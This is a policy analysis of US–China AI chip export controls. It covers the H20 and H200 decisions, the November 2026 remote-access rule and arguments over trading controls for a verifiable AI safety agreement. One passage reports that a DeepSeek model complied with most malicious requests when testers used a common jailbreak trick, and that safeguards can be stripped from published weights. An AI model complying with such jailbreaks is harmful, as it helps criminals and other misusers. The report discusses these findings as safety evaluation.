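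The remaining argument is that chips are a test of Washington's sincerity. In a May 2026 analysis, three research assistants at Fudan's AI governance centre call the chip issue the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogues. Both governments can see whether licences are granted and shipments arrive, while a promise to cooperate on safety is hard to check. The research assistants expect gradual, technical consultations rather than one sweeping relaxation. They also write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval", meaning sales on terms that Washington sets and can change, in place of fair market access.

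This comes close to making chips an agenda item for the AI dialogue, but the authors are junior scholars, not officials, and they do not suggest China should stay away from the dialogue if the United States fails the test. Chip sales are also a poor test of whether the United States is sincere about AI safety. A US government could sincerely want to keep AI-designed viruses away from terrorists and still refuse to sell chips that might help the Chinese military, or it could sell chips purely for money while caring little about safety.

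### What exactly to ease

Xiao writes that progress would be easier if the governments avoided new rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". This is a small request, because it would leave every existing chip control in place and change only the timing of new ones. Even so, Washington announced the remote-access rule just before the Shenzhen summit. Frequent meetings could also make the request more restrictive. With four presidential meetings planned between May and December 2026, a ban on new rules for a month or two before each one would have left Washington hardly any time to issue them that autumn. An agreement on timing would need to specify how long the quiet period lasts and which meetings it covers.

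Some Western analysts also want Washington to reassure Beijing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Grace Werner make this case in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025). They think building powerful AI takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. China already has the people, and Washington cannot keep it short of computing power forever. Each tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold improvement in performance, so the United States cannot rely on outspending China to stay far ahead. Brundage and Werner conclude that the controls have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable". Since China will have powerful AI anyway, Americans' safety will depend partly on how safely the Chinese build and use it.

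Brundage and Werner then argue that Beijing might cut corners on safety, attack the chip supply chain or speed up plans to invade Taiwan if it thought American AI endangered Communist Party rule. They therefore want Washington to make clear that it does not aim to destabilise the Chinese government, and to seek a safety agreement that each side can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

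They do not name any chip rule that Washington should ease. Their argument supports reassurance, some of which a government can offer through its statements and military policy while keeping the controls. Even if the controls only buy time, as they believe, a delay of a year or two could be valuable if governments used it to make AI safer. Paul Triolo's sliding scale is more specific, but it would give China much more than Xiao asks for.

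Anyone who wants to ease the controls to win cooperation has to explain what China would do in return. Beijing has set no precondition, so it has not specified the terms of a trade. Nor has it promised in any of its statements to take a particular safety measure if the controls are lifted. Washington would have to act first and hope that Chinese officials became more forthcoming.

### The suspicion that Beijing wants the hardware back

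Skeptics in Washington reply that Beijing uses safety talks to regain access to restricted hardware. The Republican legislators who wrote to Raimondo in 2023 were similarly suspicious of Chinese offers of working groups. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned in May 2026 that it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States. Bessent's view of the talks supports the controls for a different reason. He says China is interested in discussing guardrails because the United States is ahead, which implies that selling China the chips to catch up would remove its reason to talk.

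Skeptics can point out that China keeps repeating the complaint. It put a sentence on supply chains into a document about AI governance, protested in Geneva and included technology transfer in its UN resolution. They can also point out that Beijing has not published an agenda for the new dialogue and that Chinese companies have a modest record on safety. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any model release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. On this view, a government mainly concerned with safety would have asked more of its own industry first.

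These facts are consistent with Beijing using the AI talks to regain access to chips, but other facts fit that explanation less well. Xi agreed to the talks in 2023, a month after Washington had tightened the chip rules, and the Geneva meeting went ahead without any easing of those rules. Beijing can also bargain for chips more effectively in the trade talks, where it can use rare earths as leverage. When Washington did license H200 sales, Beijing held back from buying, which is odd if it had entered the AI talks to get chips.

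There are also signs that Chinese concern about AI is genuine. Thorbecke reports that monthly Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article does not call for a slowdown, and some readers see it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Still, Chinese leaders could fear dangerous AI and also want better chips, just as American officials want both safety and a lead. Thorbecke accepts that Beijing's fear of containment is real but opposes trading chips for promises about risks that "know no borders".

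## Chips as goods to trade: the H20 and H200 decisions

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the second Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, allowed those sales again, approved sales of the much stronger H200, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Officials' reasons included national security, competition with Huawei, revenue for the US government and access to Chinese rare earths. Biden's officials had said the controls were not negotiable, but Trump's officials named terms for easing them, which in two cases were a percentage of sales.

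### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 calculates too slowly to be much use for training large models, but it moves data quickly, which suits inference. On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip of similar performance, to China. The same day, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. China had put seven rare earths under export control a few days earlier. According to Rhodium Group, BIS had not published the licence requirement as a rule by July, so the administration could drop it without a formal repeal.

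Fortune (2025) reported in May that Nvidia had written off $4.5 billion of inventory it could no longer sell. Researchers at Fudan University cite a further $2.5 billion of H20s that the company could not deliver that quarter, and potential losses of $8 billion in the next. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said American policy was based on the assumption that China could not make AI chips. Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that he had already called export control "a failure".

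Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that this was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, which Chinese licensing had made scarce. But after the London trade talks in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

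The two statements are hard to reconcile. Lutnick's account fits the timing, since car makers needed the magnets that summer, but he also had a motive for giving it. Describing the ban as a bargaining chip from the start made its reversal look planned. Huang's lobbying could explain the decision without any exchange. Whichever account was true, Chinese negotiators had heard Lutnick, whose department oversees export controls, say publicly that Washington had given up a chip control in return for minerals.

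### A share of the revenue, and a reluctant customer

In August 2025 Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China, an arrangement whose legality is disputed. The payment did not change what a Chinese buyer could do with the H20. Either the chip was too dangerous to sell in April, in which case 15 percent of the revenue was poor compensation for the risk, or it was harmless and the security case for the April ban had been weak. A defender could answer that the risk was small and the money worth having, but that concedes that the government was willing to trade the control for money.

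Chinese officials were instead pressing Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal, according to a Financial Times report cited by Newsio. Huawei was short of this memory, so easier access would have helped China finish more accelerators of its own, whereas H20 sales would only have let Chinese companies buy more of Nvidia's.

Beijing also stepped up its efforts to steer Chinese companies away from the H20. Within weeks of the July decision, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged "backdoor", a hidden way to access the chip from outside (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025). In September the regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, and Beijing said the company had broken China's anti-monopoly law. China already had energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred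 the H20 from data centres, though Rhodium Group says officials might not enforce them.

One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 collection of comments by China specialists, thought Beijing was putting pressure on Nvidia to gain leverage over Huang, who had influence with Trump. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry, and both could be true. Huang said that autumn that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The company now assumed no sales there in its forecasts, according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*.

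### Rare earths and the Busan truce

The clearest exchange of one export control for another came that autumn and did not involve Nvidia. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to cover any company at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary whose name was not on the list. The new rule covered thousands of such subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced far wider controls on rare earths. These copied the way American rules reach foreign factories, and would have required licences even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material.

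Trump and Xi both backed down at Busan on 30 October. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period but kept the licensing system it had created in April. China also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The truce was a more orderly trade than the H20 decision. Each government suspended a recent measure of the same general kind for the same length of time, and each could reinstate its measure if the other did. Neither had to trust the other on anything hard to verify. But the truce mostly returned both sides to their September positions, and it did not change the limits on chip performance.

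Beijing was also getting Washington to hold off on new restrictions, which is harder to notice than the repeal of existing ones. After talks in Madrid in September, Bessent said that China had got "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off". Another specialist in ChinaFile wrote that fear of losing rare-earth supplies was making the administration reluctant to expand its chip controls. Washington gives up little when it makes such a promise, but officials who later find a gap in the controls must choose between closing it and keeping the truce.

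### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 3 December 2025, Huang discussed export controls with Trump and then met Republican senators. He told reporters that Nvidia could not keep degrading the chips it sold to China because "they won't accept that", as Fortune (2025) reported. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would receive 25 percent. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of computing power, and is good at training as well as inference.

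The January 2026 BIS rule put this into effect. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that met two limits, and it attached conditions to each sale:

- The chip's TPP had to be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800.
- The exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed.
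- The total processing power of a chip model shipped to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, including remote users, and could not put the chips to military use.

The volume cap partly addresses Saif Khan's objection to unlimited sales, but it still allows sales equal to half of American purchases, which is a great many chips. The government collected its 25 percent as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States, pay the duty and send them on to China. This route "infuriated China hawks", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing was not pleased either. Fudan's researchers write that the detour through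 American laboratories increased Chinese fears of tampering, and that paying the charge could look like accepting Washington's right to tax China's computing infrastructure.

It is less clear what China gave for the H200. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says that Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement, which followed the Busan summit and months of lobbying by Huang. Neither government has announced a Chinese concession specifically in return. Trump may have meant the approval to help maintain the truce, or he may have accepted Huang's commercial argument.

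### Licensed chips that China would not admit

By the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000, for a total of up to about 750,000 chips. At full speed, 75,000 H200s could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the two governments had discussed chips at the summit. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on 14 May that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said they did not come up at all. The next day, Trump told reporters that the subject "didn't come up" and that China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. Later in the same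 conversation, he said that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that".

These remarks are poor evidence of what the leaders discussed, but they show that the administration had no agreed position. Greer's answer kept export controls out of the negotiation, while Trump's left room to include them. A Chinese official reading both would have had good reason to wait for Trump's decision.

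Lutnick testified that spring that Nvidia had completed no H200 sales and that Chinese policy was an impediment. In July a US trade official said that "very few" had reached China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking deliveries. Fudan's researchers object to blaming only Beijing, since Washington's own conditions and security reviews also slowed the sales. That objection was fair in May, but by November Beijing was plainly the main obstacle. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips lacked only Beijing's permission.

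Some chips still got through the blockade. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October 2026, which would have brought the US government around $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price. Those sales probably did not include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price.

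On 17 November, Colette Kress of Nvidia said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and planned no more sales. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government had meanwhile moved to restrict chips that Chinese companies used remotely, without importing them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, which took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule treats a Chinese company's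 foreign subsidiaries as Chinese.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, so the threshold in H200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among them. It also covers some later changes of use, such as transferring chips to a data centre that has begun to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt from this separate requirement.

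The remote-access rule seems inconsistent with the H200 policy. Washington had licensed individual Chinese companies to buy 75,000 H200s each, but it now wanted to require approval for any foreign data centre that rented Chinese customers the equivalent of 758. One justification is that foreign data centres can offer chips that are much more powerful than the H200 and that Chinese companies cannot legally import. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the January H200 policy, so Nvidia could in principle resume H200 sales while the remote-access rule stays in force.

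Domestic politics helps explain the rule's timing. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after the alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. Morrison Foerster says observers expected the next Congress to examine the administration's record closely. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad.

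The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits other parts of the government, the Treasury and the National Security Council, with writing the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and would also bargain over the rule, whether in the trade talks or the AI dialogue. The timing leaves room for bargaining too, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, before the public comment period closes on 19 January and before existing operators need their licences. None of this proves that Bessent designed the rule as a bargaining chip, but he could soften it in January with little legal difficulty, and Chinese officials can see that from the dates.

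Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion" that went against the two countries' "common understandings", according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures but also asked Washington to settle the matter through consultation. An obvious countermeasure was to let the pause on China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports expire as scheduled in late November.

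Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump to Shenzhen with unusual warmth. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing blame the new restrictions on divisions within the administration, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with the president. She thinks Xi's team now needs to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier American officials before the Miami summit.

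### The commercial case for sales

Huang made the commercial case for selling to China most often. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", and BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* quotes him as saying the policy had "largely backfired". Chip design costs billions of dollars before the first sale, so a company with more customers can spend more on its next chip. Phil Kerpen, a free-market campaigner writing in The Washington Times in May 2026, argued on these grounds that the controls amount to sanctions on the United States.

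The revenue argument is sound for Nvidia's shareholders but weaker as national policy. Fudan's researchers cite figures showing that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from more than 20 percent to about 5 percent, while Nvidia still led the world in AI chips. The January rule also required proof that Chinese sales would not delay American orders, probably because officials thought American customers might want the same factory capacity. In a shortage, sales to China may simply displace sales to other customers.

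Kerpen also argued that legal sales reduce smuggling, because buyers who can get slightly older chips openly have less reason to buy from smugglers. This is plausible for companies that would be content with an H200, though not for those that want the newest chips. He is less convincing when he says that controls are futile because China needs only one smuggled chip to copy the design. China's difficulty is manufacturing, and having a chip to copy does not provide the machines or the years of factory experience needed to produce it in large numbers.

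Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, put more weight on Chinese dependence on American technology. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Sacks argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the income to build better chips and sell them abroad. The dependence is real, because most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving them to Huawei's equivalent takes time and introduces errors. Each year a Chinese company stays with Nvidia, it adds to the code it would have to convert.

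Rhodium Group doubts that this would keep China dependent. Huawei is working on software to run CUDA programs on its own chips, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to support it after seeing Washington cut off supplies. Rhodium also argues that easing controls as Chinese chips improve creates a perverse incentive. If better Huawei chips lead Washington to release better Nvidia chips, China can get both by investing in Huawei, so the policy encourages investment in the industry it is supposed to hold back.

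Dependence and leverage, both of which Lutnick wanted, also conflict. Chinese companies will build their business on American chips only if they expect the supply to continue, but Washington can extract rare earths or other concessions only by making them fear that it might stop. Frequent threats destroy companies' confidence in the supply, and without that confidence they won't rely on the chips enough for a threat to work. The 25 percent charge further discourages reliance by making American chips more expensive.

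### The critics' case

Critics of the sales think that even the weaker H20 was worth controlling. Rhodium Group points out that Chinese developers need huge amounts of inference capacity to use AI in factories, logistics and services, and that Huawei could not supply it. The H20 eased that shortage, and the H200 can also train new models. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, so his statement leaves the administration some room to allow its sale.

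Other critics object more to what the sales suggest about US bargaining than to the chips themselves. One ChinaFile contributor wrote that China's cut in magnet exports had wrongly convinced Washington that Beijing had all the leverage, and that Trump had then made a series of concessions for "little to nothing in return". This is too harsh for the whole period, since the United States got magnet exports resumed and the October controls suspended. It fits the H200 decision better, because China made no visible concession in return.

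### What Beijing could learn from the sequence

By the end of 2025, Chinese officials had good evidence that Washington would trade away some of its controls. Lutnick had named terms for the H20, and Washington had suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year in an open exchange. But the administration did not offer Nvidia's newest chips, and Rhodium Group expected it to keep the controls on chipmaking machines even as it relaxed those on chip sales, because the machine controls hold Huawei back and so help Nvidia. Washington was most willing to sell finished chips, which Beijing least wanted to rely on. Beijing had asked for high-bandwidth memory, which would have strengthened Chinese production.

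They could also conclude that pressure works. Within five weeks of the subsidiaries rule, China had threatened the world's supply of rare earths and Washington had suspended the rule for a year. The later record is more mixed. Trump approved the H200 when China was applying no new pressure, and Washington issued the remote-access rule in 2026 even though China could still cut off rare earths. Chinese pressure seems to have worked better at reversing new American measures than at preventing them.

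The best-supported lesson is that American permissions are not permanent. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, yet Washington banned it, permitted it and then demanded a share of the revenue, all within five months. Washington barred the H200 until December 2025 and had approved it for named customers by the following May, but by November the chip was no longer on its way to China. A Chinese company that planned a data centre around either chip would have taken a large risk with a supplier it could not sue. These reversals made it easier for Beijing to defend its refusal of the chips to Chinese companies that wanted to buy them. They do not fully explain the refusal, because Beijing was already steering companies away from the H20 in 2024, before the first reversal.

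If Beijing thinks a licence may last only months, it will offer little for one in any later bargain over AI, and certainly not a lasting limit on its own AI programme.

### No safety commitment in return

Neither government has published anything suggesting that Washington asked for an AI safety commitment in exchange for the H20 or the H200. Officials justified the sales by citing magnets, revenue and competition with Huawei. The January rule contains security conditions, such as the ban on military use and the screening of remote users, but these bind exporters and individual buyers, not the Chinese government. They also do not cover how a buyer tests a powerful model or whether it releases one that could help a terrorist.

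The May 2026 talks in Beijing would have been a natural occasion for such a request, because Washington had just approved the ten buyers and the presidents were discussing AI safety. Stan notes that they signed nothing on safety. In Shenzhen six months later, the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened the controls three days earlier, so a concession on chips did not coincide with a safety agreement at either meeting.

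American negotiators may have asked in private for a Chinese promise on AI safety and been refused. They seem unlikely to have obtained one, since the administration was defending unpopular chip sales to a sceptical Congress and such a promise would have been one of its best arguments.

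## The view that controls should be traded only for a verifiable safety agreement

According to its officials, the second Trump administration eased chip controls in exchange for revenue and rare-earth magnets. Some specialists would ease them only in exchange for an AI safety agreement that the United States could verify. Until China signed one, they would keep the controls or tighten them. They expect Beijing to accept limits on AI more readily if China is well behind and short of computing power than if it is about to catch up.

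### The debate of May 2026

On 6 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI. According to the news site Domino Theory, specialists then disagreed about what to do with the chip controls. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted Washington to tighten them, and so did Anthropic. Paul Triolo objected that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who also works at the Council, thought Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed that the United States had to stay ahead but did not say how the controls should be used.

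Mallaby told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but that loosening them to get a nonproliferation agreement would be "a trade worth considering". He therefore does not really belong with those who want looser controls before talks. Most of the argument for using the controls as leverage comes from McGuire and Anthropic, but neither names a control that Washington should relax in return.

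### Why a larger lead might bring an agreement

McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a country close behind in a race has little reason to accept limits. He put China eight months behind, which matches a Commerce Department analysis of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro reported in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). A limit at that distance could stop China just before it caught up. If China were 18 to 24 months behind and losing ground, a limit that also bound the United States would protect China from falling further behind. McGuire thinks Beijing would then want even modest constraints on American AI, and would comply with the agreement for fear that Washington would detect and punish cheating.

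In this version, Washington offers restraint in its own AI development. The controls stay in place and make that restraint valuable by widening the US lead. In Mallaby's version, Washington offers to loosen the controls. McGuire does not include this kind of exchange among the ways to change Beijing's mind. He says Washington could loosen the controls and hope for good faith, tighten them, or wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis. He rejects loosening as a gamble on Chinese goodwill, but releasing chips in stages would make the gamble much smaller.

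McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control policy during the first Trump administration, and he expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI as arms control. Chinese military strategists, he writes, believe that concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon AI official Mark Beall recalls mentioning American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This belief is a problem for McGuire's own plan, because if Chinese leaders think Moscow lost by making concessions to a stronger rival, they may be especially unwilling to sign an agreement when they are furthest behind.

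A lead could also give the United States time to make its own AI safer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the country were two years ahead, it might spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead. With an eight-month lead, the same six months would leave it two months ahead. Amodei accepted the common objection to AI regulation, that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it, and saw export controls as perhaps the best answer. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

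The plan works only if controls lengthen the U.S. lead, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lead at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while Washington was tightening the controls. But in a debate with Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire argues that the controls hurt China more as frontier models need more chips. He estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He also blames loopholes that let Chinese companies legally train models on American cloud services. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts some of this use, so its effects should help show whether the loopholes or the controls themselves were at fault.

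The last step in the argument is that easing controls before a deal would gain Washington nothing, because it cannot offer China chips that China is already free to buy. Governments that scrap weapons usually do so under a treaty, not in the hope of getting one. The H200 decision fits this reasoning, because Washington approved the sales and announced no safety commitment in return. Those who favour easing first reply that it could create goodwill. In June 2026, Amodei described chip controls as one of several policies that "preserve optionality", meaning they leave a later government free to choose.

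### Bessent's claim that China talks because America leads

The best-known version of the leverage argument is Bessent's remark that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead." He made it on 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, and added that the talks would be different if China were as far ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also reports Bessent's claim that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the US lead.

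The CNBC remark is mainly about why Washington feels able to talk. It is plausible but reveals little about China's motives. Only the claim about Beijing's interest supports using controls as leverage, and the history of the talks fits it poorly. The United States was also ahead in 2025, when the two governments held no AI talks. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council under Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Trump administration did not want talks, and that Vice President JD Vance and others mocked the idea of AI safety. In the same conversation, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that, as far as he could tell, it was the Americans who were pushing to put AI safety on the summit agenda.

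Gewirtz thinks the administration changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic released it in April 2026, only to selected partners. Mythos may have alarmed Beijing too, which would partly support Bessent, since China had no model to match it. But agreeing to talk about a frightening technology is a much smaller step than accepting limits on it. Bessent also had reason to credit the talks to American strength, because his government had just cleared H200 sales to Chinese companies and faced criticism for it at home.

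Beall goes further than Bessent, writing that the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing "because there was no leverage" and that Washington has leverage now. If he means chips, the timing doesn't support his claim. Washington had tightened the controls seven months before Geneva, and by May 2026 it was licensing a much more powerful chip than any it had allowed in 2024.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

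Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on the same day as Bessent's remarks, describes two possible scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and closes the gaps in its controls on chipmaking tools. It also acts against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's better one. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and the United States has "significant leverage" over Beijing. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic fears that in such a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate.

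Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the American lead is large. But neither scenario includes a signed agreement. The paper also suggests using the leverage for "strategic competition" and trade as well as AI governance. A president who used it to get better trade terms might have little left for safety.

The company has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese developers, whose models are often cheaper, and tighter controls would limit the computing power those developers can use. It also needs large numbers of AI chips, which are scarce, and may find them easier to get if Nvidia sells fewer to China. It has little Chinese business to lose. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said it had refused since September 2025 to serve any company with majority owners from restricted regions such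 as China. Chhabra and McGuire are also defending a policy they helped to make, since both worked on the chip controls under Biden.

None of this makes the argument wrong, and some of the paper's evidence comes from outside the company. A US government testing centre found that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

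These facts are a stronger argument for an agreement than for a longer US lead. If a Chinese company releases the weights of a model as dangerous as Mythos, criminals will have it whether the United States is six or 24 months ahead. A longer lead would give defenders more time to fix vulnerable software, but only Beijing can stop the release, which is why Mallaby wants a deal.

### Agreements that would use chip controls

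Mallaby imagines an agreement in which both governments review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and bar companies from publishing the weights. He thinks other countries would have to go along, because none has its own chips and models. Easing chip controls would be the "sweetener" for China. He bases his hope that Beijing might agree on about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour, mostly with researchers and technology companies. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerating.

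The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, gather them at monitored sites and track new ones. The treaty would cap the number of operations in a training run and allow runs below a lower threshold without approval. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking supplies from countries that stayed out.

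China would therefore escape the controls by joining the agreement, but inspectors could monitor the chips it received, so it would not have the unrestricted access it has asked for. The United States would accept the same monitoring and the same cap. This differs greatly from the aim of McGuire and Anthropic, who want the United States to keep its lead.

The treaty's drafters think countries could verify such limits because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. But Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if governments later wanted to verify an agreement through the chips themselves. If the controls push China to build a complete chip industry of its own, inspectors will also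 find it harder to count Chinese chips.

### Whether Washington would spend the lead on safety

The United States might use a larger lead to race faster. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in 2026, and McGuire describes the largest possible lead as the "North Star" of American policy, arguing that being further ahead is always better. A government that believed this would never consider its lead large enough to stop. A lead over China would also not slow the race among American companies, since each would still fear the others.

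Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of a race in which teams lack full information about their rivals. Adding teams makes that race more dangerous when capability is low but less dangerous when it is high. This result concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the leader's margin, so it does not refute Anthropic, but it shows that weakening a rival can't be assumed to make a race safer.

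A large lead could also make the United States less willing to sign an agreement. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler, argues that China will not accept a permanently lower ceiling than the United States, so a deal to stop AI development would need equal limits. The further ahead the United States was, the more it would give up by accepting them. This is a serious objection to using controls to get a treaty like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, but it matters much less for a ban on publishing dangerous models, which would let the United States keep its lead.

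Defenders of the controls can reply that a country without a lead cannot slow down safely, so the controls at least keep that option open. That is fair, but it means a lead is necessary for safety, not that it is enough. Defenders would have a stronger case if they also supported a law on how to use the time a lead provides, such as mandatory testing before release.

### Leverage that Washington never uses

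If Washington never says what would end the controls, Beijing has no reason to see them as anything but an attempt to deny it chips. McGuire wants safety talks that leave out export controls altogether. Chinese officials would hear much the same message from him as they did from the Biden administration, that the controls are not negotiable. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would reject any "chips for safety" deal.

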